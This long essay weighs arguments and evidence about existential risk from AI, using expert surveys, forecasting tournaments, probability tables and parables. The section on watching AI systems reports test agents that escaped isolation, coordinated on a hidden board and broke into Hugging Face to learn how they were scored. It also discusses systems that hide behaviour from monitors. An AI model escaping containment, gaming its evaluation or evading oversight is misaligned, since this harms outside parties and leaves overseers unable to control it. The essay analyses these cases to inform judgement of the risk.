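Critics often cite three documents from 2023. One was an open letter that asked developers to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Another was a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The third was an article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. None of them gave a date for the disaster or predicted that the models available then would cause it. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might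 arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be shown to be wrong before 2043.

Safety advocates have made some mistakes. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls on models starting at 10^23 operations of training compute, although companies had already released models above that size. The threshold looks much too low in hindsight, though it wasn't a forecast.

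In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default lead to human extinction. This is the failed prediction that should worry believers most, because he used the same kind of reasoning about an unprecedented technology that he later applied to AI. Since then he has mostly refused to say when disaster will come. That may be honest, because you can believe that something will happen without knowing when, but it also means that a year without disaster can't prove him wrong.

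Alexander replies that sensible caution will produce a series of false alarms. Suppose a doctor keeps doubling the dose of an experimental drug, and a colleague warns each time that the new dose might be toxic. The patient is fine after the first three doses. It would still be foolish to conclude that the drug is safe at every dose, because the colleague knew only that there was probably a toxic threshold, not where it was.

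Simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI becomes catastrophic at one of the next ten increases in scale, with each equally likely, and a 50% chance that it becomes catastrophic at none of them.

| Increases that passed safely | Chance that a later one is catastrophic | Chance that the very next one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
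| 6 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% |

Each safe increase should make you less worried overall, so the critics are right that the record is some evidence against the danger. But it should also make you slightly more worried about the next increase, because there are fewer increases left at which the danger could appear. After three false alarms, you would still have most of your original worry.

A reader asked Alexander when someone who keeps warning of a danger should admit that it isn't coming. He gave the example of Fidel Castro, whose death people predicted for years before it happened. If Castro had lived to 110, you should barely have begun to suspect that he was immortal, but if he had lived to 150, you should have taken the idea seriously. We can judge this because we know how long people live. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so two people can see the same models released without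 disaster and reasonably disagree about how reassured to be.

The answer also depends on how confident the warning was. Someone who says before each increase that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe expects 19 out of 20 increases to be safe, so three safe ones barely count against him. Someone who was 90% sure that one of the first three would be catastrophic has done much worse, because three safe increases are ten times as likely if there was no risk as they are if his estimate was right. Anyone who accuses AI safety advocates of crying wolf should therefore say how likely those advocates claimed a catastrophe was.

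The calculation assumes that the threshold stays fixed as developers approach it. One of Alexander's readers disagreed, arguing that people get better at containing dangerous AI by practising on weaker systems, and that defenders with many such systems could probably stop a stronger one. If he is right, each safe increase makes the next one safer. But the practice helps only if the weaker systems fail in the same ways as the stronger ones. A system that behaved well because it was still too weak to escape correction would give developers no practice in handling one strong enough to escape.

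## What can someone who distrusts the arguments rely on instead?

Alexander could stop judging books like Velikovsky's himself because archaeologists had already judged them and agreed with one another. Someone who distrusts his own reaction to the arguments for AI doom can look for something similar to rely on, such as the opinions of AI researchers or of people with a record of accurate forecasts, or the behavior of AI systems. The answer depends heavily on which he chooses. The typical AI researcher puts the risk at about 10%, while some of the best forecasters have put it well below 1%.

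### Asking AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. AI Impacts asked the researchers how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the survey by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

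Someone who trusts every respondent equally should adopt the mean of their probabilities, which is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. With either figure, someone who defers to these researchers can't dismiss AI doom or agree with Soares that its probability is above 95%.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts wrote to replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this objection for the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall, so people who already cared about the issue can't have produced that figure.

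But this finding makes the survey less useful to someone looking for an authority. If researchers who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure doesn't reflect much study. Many of them may have answered 5% to mean only that disaster is unlikely but possible. AI Impacts agrees that there is little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. It defends the survey partly by noting that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried, which would have been reassuring if true.

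The answers also depend on the wording. The 2024 respondents thought it as likely as not that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the corresponding year was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the two answers are 56 years apart, and Portfolio says the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Alexander would have had less reason to rely on archaeologists if their answers had been this inconsistent.

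### Who counts as an expert?

People who build AI systems know how training works, but the AI doom argument also depends on whether a system with the wrong goals could overpower humanity, and on how companies and governments would respond to early warnings. Publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make anyone an expert on those questions. Archaeologists can dig up a city and find that a theory about it was wrong, but nobody has had a superintelligence to study.

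You could consult a broader group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study in which 272 international experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. The study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and single hurricanes have cost more than that, so the result is less alarming than it sounds beside the AI Impacts survey. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the study just after Geoffrey Hinton's remark that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone "doesn't seem unreasonable", although the two similar figures describe completely different outcomes.

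People also choose their field partly because of what they believe about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to build it, and someone who expects it to achieve little will probably work on something else. Safety research tends to select for pessimists, since many safety researchers took the job because they were worried. By contrast, hardly anyone becomes an archaeologist because they already have an opinion about Velikovsky.

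In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about the harm AI is doing now. But it means that a count of experts who "worry about extinction" can be very high or very low, depending on how you ask.

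### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 several people who had worked at leading AI companies said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that developers themselves "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is out. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

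The non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were overrepresented.

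These people may know things that outsiders don't, because companies test systems internally before releasing them. If Christiano became more worried because of something he saw a system do, his alarm is evidence that a reader couldn't get from an essay. But if an expert is worried because he found the usual arguments convincing, his worry adds little. If an essay convinces a hundred people, that shows it is convincing, which the reader already knew from his own reaction. AI researchers are probably better than the reader at judging the technical steps, so their agreement is some evidence that those steps are right, but they could share his weaknesses in judging the rest.

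It therefore helps to ask what changed an expert's mind. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that recent systems had persuaded him otherwise. He was responding to events he understood unusually well. But they changed his view of how soon such an AI might arrive, and he still needed an argument to conclude that it would be dangerous.

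In her interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Warnings about AI may advertise a company's products, but they may also hurt the company if governments believe them and restrict it. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. That is an honourable reason to stay, but people who stay for that reason have to believe both that the danger is real and that they are helping. Coxon's warning is less open to suspicion because he gave up his job when he made it.

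The warnings haven't produced a consensus. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) described a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Calling a risk plausible doesn't assign it a probability, and a researcher can want to slow AI development without thinking that AI will probably kill us.

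AI systems' own estimates of the risk shouldn't count as the opinion of even one more expert, because the systems are probably repeating what they have read. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 LLMs from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their answers agreed with the latest human median. LLMs learn from text that people have written, including published surveys and essays about AI risk, which probably explains the agreement.

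### Asking forecasters

Someone who doubts that AI researchers can predict the future could consult *superforecasters*, the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments. They earned the title on questions that are settled within a year or two, such as election outcomes, and seldom have special knowledge of the subject.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, then in mixed groups of superforecasters and experts, and finally with access to another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them reason to argue well and to listen.

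Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. By the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2.13%.

The institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read each other's arguments, talked to outside experts and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

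The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the participants had misunderstood each other or refused to engage. The two groups expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030. They disagreed mainly about the more distant future, and about how much evidence it takes to believe in something unprecedented.

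| Whose estimate | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Collaboration, worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Collaboration, sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

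Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Permanent disempowerment is easier to imagine than the death of nearly everyone, and the question put to the AI researchers set no deadline. But the two groups in the collaboration answered the same question, and one group's answer was over 160 times the other's. Someone who wants to avoid judging the arguments has to decide which group to trust, and asking them won't settle that, because each group has already heard the other out and remained unconvinced.

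The superforecasters may not have changed their views because they were following Alexander's policy. They could equally have been sceptical because of base rates, since good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Much of the argument between the two groups was about whether AI resembles those past cases.

### Were the forecasters right about AI?

The tournament also included shorter-term questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on AI than the experts. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters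 9.7%.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts' forecast was better, but both groups had thought the result unlikely.

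This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on the pace of AI than on other subjects, but a much weaker reason to prefer the experts' estimate of extinction. Benchmark scores were rising quickly in 2022, and a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would have done better without a view on whether AI is dangerous. The institute also found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term, so we can't use their accuracy to tell which group has the right estimate of extinction.

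In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which respondents estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

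If you relied on the sceptics because you expected advanced AI to be a long way off, faster progress should move you some way towards the worried group's view. It should move you less if you relied on them because you thought even very advanced AI would remain under control, though it also leaves less time to find out whether you are right.

### Watching what AI systems do

People who practice epistemic learned helplessness discount arguments because someone can write a convincing one whether or not its conclusion is true. That reason doesn't apply in the same way to events, since whether an AI system broke into a company's computers doesn't depend on how well anyone describes it. Like Omar, they should therefore keep learning from events, because otherwise nothing would ever change their minds.

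He still learns of events through reports, and journalists pick dramatic events to cover. He may also need an argument to decide what an event means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters disagreed about how soon governments would restrict the publication of dangerous AI. Both sides fitted Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release into what they already thought. Those who expected early restrictions took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late ones argued that voluntary restraint would replace government action.

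The most important event so far took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could attack computer systems. It meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

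METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

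### Which premises does the break-in support?

The incident is good evidence for the premise that an AI system may pursue a high score in ways its developers never intended. Earlier examples mostly came from games and small experiments, and the harm stayed inside them, but here the agents harmed a real company. They also obtained access they weren't supposed to have because it was useful for their task, which, according to the AI doom argument, a capable system would do with almost any goal. The delay before OpenAI noticed is evidence about another premise, that developers may fail to supervise systems they consider contained.

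The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems will try to seize power. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack computers, so the only part they came up with themselves was attacking a target outside the test. Their goal seems to have been quite narrow, and METR's account doesn't describe a plan that extended beyond the evaluation. The 700 agents also don't count as 700 separate failures, because they shared a message board where one agent's idea could spread to the rest.

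The incident is weak evidence for or against the premise that a dangerous system would behave well until nobody could correct it. These agents misbehaved while people could easily correct them, and people found out within days. An optimist can say that we would learn to control AI through survivable failures like this one. A pessimist can answer that the incident exposed the careless systems, and that a more capable one would have waited.

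It also doesn't show that an AI could defeat humanity, or that it could improve itself without limit. On self-improvement, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions existing systems that propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. The paper adds that these results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

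To turn the break-in into a likelihood ratio, you need to estimate how likely such an incident was to have happened by now if AI doom is true, and how likely if it is false. Suppose you put the first at 90% and the second at 50%, because hurried companies would make mistakes like this anyway. The ratio is then 1.8, so a reader who started at 2% should go to about 3.5%, and one who started at 10% should go to about 17%. If you think the incident was 85% likely even if doom is false, the ratio is only 1.06, and the first reader barely moves. The break-in itself is beyond dispute, but its probability if doom is false is a judgement, and advocates on either side will readily offer an estimate that favours their view.

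The response to the incident is also evidence. Many versions of the AI doom argument assume that competition will keep companies from slowing down even when they see danger. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. If they follow through, that will be some evidence against the assumption. Irving doesn't think it is enough. SMARTmania reports that he thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could simply stop.

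### If you expect to be alarmed later

A common response is to wait and see, keeping a low estimate of the risk for now and planning to worry when AI does something frightening. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this is often inconsistent, because someone who already expects future evidence to alarm them should be somewhat more worried now.

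This follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Your present estimate should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. Suppose you put AI doom at 2%. You also think there is an even chance that by 2030 AI agents will be doing most AI research and will have caused several more incidents like the one in July, and you admit that you would then put doom at 20%. Even if you would drop to zero otherwise, the average is

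0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%

so you can't consistently be at 2% now. You could raise your estimate to at least 10%. Or you could decide that those events are much less likely than you said (10% at most), or that they would alarm you much less (taking you to 4% at most). What you can't do is keep all three of your original numbers.

Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because their gut feelings lag behind their abstract beliefs. He had thought about AI risk for years, but it felt more real to him once he could see systems that behaved in the ways he had read about. If he had already expected such systems, seeing them shouldn't have changed his estimate of the risk much.

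The rule lets you keep your estimate even if you can imagine being more worried later, because you may also become less worried. Someone at 10% might expect either bad news that raises his estimate to 18% or good news that lowers it to 2%, with equal probability. His average is still 10%, so he has nothing to correct. Carlsmith's argument applies to people who expect their estimates to move in one direction, as someone probably does if he says "I'll worry when it gets closer" and thinks that it will get closer.

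A more serious problem is that someone who distrusts his own mind may expect to be frightened in 2030 for bad reasons, perhaps because everyone around him is frightened or because he has read a brilliant book. The rule that you should already believe what you expect to believe later covers only changes of mind that you would regard as reasonable. If you know that you will be drunk tonight and feel sure you can drive, that shouldn't make you any surer of it now. So a person who holds this stance can ignore the alarm he expects to feel after reading future essays, but he can't ignore the alarm he expects to feel after future events, because he accepts events as evidence.

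If forecasters have underestimated AI progress several times in a row, they should expect to be surprised in the same direction again, and they can correct for it now. AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. That could be a reasonable response to unforeseeable news, but a researcher who had expected AI to improve this much should already have held the higher estimate.

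You can guard against making excuses later by writing down in advance what would change your mind. The participants in the adversarial collaboration did something like this. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points between the two groups by only about one. The groups might therefore remain far apart even after such a finding, but committing themselves in advance at least made it harder to explain the result away.

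An ordinary reader can do the same with a sheet of paper. He could write down how likely he thinks it is that, by the end of 2027, a developer will discover an AI system that had hidden its behaviour from its monitors for months, first assuming AI doom is coming and then assuming it isn't. If he had done this in 2023 for an AI system breaking into a real company during a test, he would have known by August 2026 how much to change his mind. He should also write down something that would reassure him, such as two years of much more capable agents without another break-in.

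## Does the stance license ignoring real risks?

Waiting to see what happens works only if a danger shows signs while people can still respond. One premise of the AI doom argument is that a dangerous system would behave well until nobody could correct it. If that is true, the only warning may be an argument, which a person who has resolved to ignore arguments would disregard. Critics of epistemic learned helplessness consider this its worst fault.

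### Dangers that appear first as arguments

A defender of the stance can answer that you have to judge a policy by all the arguments it applies to. Suppose that for every convincing warning of catastrophe that is true, fifty are false. Ignoring all of them is the better policy if missing the true one does less harm than responding to fifty false alarms. The same reasoning easily justifies ignoring theories about the Bronze Age, but it justifies ignoring warnings of human extinction only if responding to each false alarm is also extremely harmful.

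The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic are a good test of the stance. In January 2020 hardly anyone outside China had seen the disease, but the argument that it could spread widely was short and easy to follow. If infections double every five days (a figure picked for easy arithmetic), they grow about 4,000-fold in two months, so 300 infections become more than a million.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander recalls how doctors answered people who worried that the virus could spread between humans. The doctors found no studies of the question in the literature and told everyone to relax because there was no evidence. Alexander gives no source, and he is probably combining what many people said into one story. But the reasoning he describes is mistaken, because scientists had only just discovered the virus, and a lack of studies was about equally likely whether or not it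 spread between people.

A person with the stance who deferred to those doctors would have done badly. He would have done better by watching events, as Omar does. On 23 January the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, and he could have seen from this that the government considered the virus very serious, without trusting anyone's essay. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until almost seven weeks later.

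He also had no good reason to apply the stance to the argument about doubling. Alexander limits his policy to questions that are hard to test, but anyone could check this argument against the daily case counts. Checking was worthwhile because arguments about pandemics can be wrong. In 1976, the experts' theories about swine flu were persuasive too, but no such rise in cases followed.

A daily count cannot reveal an AI system that behaves well only because it is still too weak to escape correction. A defender of the stance can say that the AI doom argument also predicts visible trouble along the way, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and that he responds to such trouble. This is a good reply for dangers that appear in smaller forms first, but it doesn't help if the first clear sign is the disaster itself.

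### When the policy spreads

Alexander's policy covers a few subjects on which he has tested himself, while modest epistemology recommends deferring to others on almost any subject. Yudkowsky attacked this broader view in a 2017 book, and anyone who has come to distrust arguments about every difficult subject, not just ancient history, has to answer his objections.

Some people support modesty with a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It shows that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same priors can't disagree if each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to less ideal reasoners. So if you and a trusted friend still disagree after a full discussion, at least one of you has probably made a mistake, and it seems arrogant to assume that it was your friend. Yudkowsky replies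 that the reasoners in the theorem agree because each works out what all the evidence, including the other's opinion, supports. They never move towards each other for the sake of agreement.

To test the modest view, he states it as a rule. Suppose you believe that you reason well because you use Bayes' rule. You then belong to a wide class of people who believe they have a good way of reasoning, including those who trust a holy book. Most people in this class think they are exceptions to its average error rate. Under the modest rule, you should assume that you make mistakes at that average rate and disregard everything that distinguishes you from the others.

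Yudkowsky points out that a real superintelligence following this rule would conclude that it was a patient in a psychiatric hospital, because everyone who has so far believed themselves vastly more intelligent than any human has been deluded. It would remember engineers building it, but it would have to ignore that memory because patients also have stories about why they are different. The rule can't be right, since good reasoning uses all the evidence you have.

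Yudkowsky also asked a defender of epistemic modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky thinks this shows that the man was already trusting his own reasoning, because he decided for himself when the majority doesn't count.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that hardly anyone holds the view he refutes. They said modest people are modest about particular subjects, for particular reasons, and can be confident about where their modesty should stop. This is a fair defence of Alexander. He distrusts himself because of what happened when he read several incompatible books about the ancient world, so he isn't disregarding what distinguishes him from other people.

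Yudkowsky has learned to defer in much the same way. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't recover. He wanted to write a careful script for other people to teach from, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. He listened to her reasons, decided he was more likely to be right, and spent about two months on a script that failed. He concluded that he was no better than her at judging which of them to trust, and he now hesitates to disagree with her. One reader thought the properly modest option was to ask an experienced teacher, and that both of them had missed it.

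A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, accepts the stance for subjects like ancient history but thinks it has "breached quarantine". In the commenter's view, a sensible response to knowing little about a subject has turned into vague doubt about anything that seems hard. The commenter thinks this is ruinous for people who work on AI alignment, because they can't follow an idea far enough to learn anything if they keep stopping to multiply the probabilities of their assumptions or to ask what some clever person would think of them.

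Another participant replied that he thinks through exotic hypotheticals all the time without first having to believe them. Szilard's example supports him, since Szilard searched for years for an element that would sustain a chain reaction without knowing that one existed. The commenter answered that confidence comes naturally once you have built a model of a problem and can see how its parts work, and that other researchers' disagreement alone should then not move you at all. The commenter admitted, though, that some fields don't allow such models.

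Their disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can build such a model of how a superintelligence would behave. A researcher can train a present-day system, change one part of the method and see what happens, so she can reasonably become confident about how that method works. Nobody can do this with a system that is smarter than its designers, so she still has Alexander's reason for caution about superintelligence, although it is no reason to stop working on the problem.

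### Experts who repeat the default

In 2022 Alexander published a set of parables that count against a policy very like his own. In one, a security guard works in a building that robbers almost never visit. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is then right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be right just as often, and the owner is paying him to notice the rare robbery.

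In another, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. She appoints volcanologists to warn her. The honest ones sometimes think the lava looks odd and tell her so. The others secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". Each time an alarm proves false, the queen punishes whoever raised it and promotes the people who were confident. After five hundred years only the rock's followers are left. When the lava changes and the earth shakes, they assure the new queen that all is well, and the eruption kills everyone.

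The queen's mistake is easy to make, because a volcano with a 0.1% chance of erupting each year has a 61% chance of staying quiet for five hundred years (0.999^500), and the rock would then have a perfect record. Suppose an honest volcanologist raises the alarm in 90% of the years with an eruption and in 2% of the years without one. She is right in 98% of years, compared with 99.9% for the rock, and she raises about 22 false alarms for every true one. But unlike the rock, which never changes anyone's estimate, her alarm increases the probability of an eruption from 0.1% to 4.3%, which is a good reason to get the boats ready.

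Alexander also worries about false consensus. Suppose you put the chance of some disaster at 0.1% because such things rarely happen. Several experts then tell you that they have looked into it and it won't happen. If they really have looked, their agreement might justify lowering your estimate to 0.001%. But if they were privately relying on the same rule of thumb as you, they have told you nothing new, and you should stay at 0.1%, because the lower estimate would understate the danger a hundredfold.

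The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to these parables one by one in *Rock is Strong*. He blames the queen for asking for warnings and then punishing the people who gave them. He says she should have rewarded warnings that were reasonable at the time, even when no eruption followed. She should also have worked out how often to expect an alarm, and become suspicious when too many years passed without one. He also suggests that she occasionally dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano to see who reports it.

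Mowshowitz also doubts that ignoring an alarm is always a failure. One of Alexander's characters is a weatherman who never forecasts hurricanes. If other forecasters' warnings each keep the ships in port, but are so vague that a hurricane follows only 2% of the time, the town may be better off listening to him. Similarly, a doctor who tells everyone to take two aspirin might miss three cancers among 160,000 patients over her career, while sparing many others needless tests and treatment. Mowshowitz adds that the tradeoff is very different if the hurricane stands for an unsafe AI or an engineered plague that could kill everyone.

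A former lifeguard made a similar point in the comments. He estimated that someone was drowning about once in every 100,000 times he checked the pool. He and his colleagues pulled a few people out each summer, and nobody drowned. A lifeguard who was right 99.9% of the time would have been useless, and even one who was right 99.999% of the time might have let a child die.

These parables seem to contradict Alexander's 2013 praise of the stance as protection against clever arguments for terrorism and quack medicine. The two positions are compatible if different people follow different policies. A baker on the island can safely ignore amateur theories about lava, provided that somebody competent is watching the volcano and will tell him if it changes. The same stance would be disastrous for a volcanologist, and for the baker too if the volcanologists had adopted it without telling him.

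With AI, it is hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Someone might start with a low estimate because predictions of doom have usually failed, then grow more confident when he sees that the best forecasters also give low estimates. But if the forecasters based their estimates on the same failed predictions, he has counted that evidence twice. A worried reader makes the same mistake if he treats experts who were all convinced by one essay as independent evidence.

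### Reassuring arguments can be wrong too

If convincing arguments often mislead you, the ones that comfort you must mislead you as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this when a scientific report puts the risk of a catastrophe very low. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, but you also need to consider the possibility that the argument is flawed. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

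P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true. Suppose a reassuring argument puts the risk of AI doom at 0.1%. You are 90% confident that it is sound, and if it isn't, you would put the risk at 5%. The total is

0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.59%

which is nearly six times the argument's own figure. Most of the risk that remains comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

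The same formula lowers your estimate when you doubt an argument for a very high risk. The table keeps the 5% fallback and compares the reassuring argument with one that puts the risk at 95%, roughly Soares's figure.

| Your confidence that the argument is sound | Argument for a 0.1% risk | Argument for a 95% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.15% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.59% | 86% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 14% |
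| 0% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who completely distrusts both arguments ends up at 5% either way. He can't use the formula alone to decide how worried to be, because it depends on a fallback figure that he has to find elsewhere. If Ruth's fallback is her base rate of 0.1%, doubting the reassuring argument won't raise her estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that the fallback figure is usually the hardest to estimate.

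There is evidence that careful arguments fail more often than people expect. A statistical analysis of medical papers suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though they try hard to avoid them. If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million.

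Physicists have made such errors even when the stakes were high. In 1954, designers from Los Alamos, whose earlier calculation about the atmosphere Cegłowski admired, predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

A safety case for an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, bounded the risk of one kind of disaster at about two in a billion per year. The argument had around thirty steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural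 collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not. They repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, so the original conclusion was right despite the flaw.

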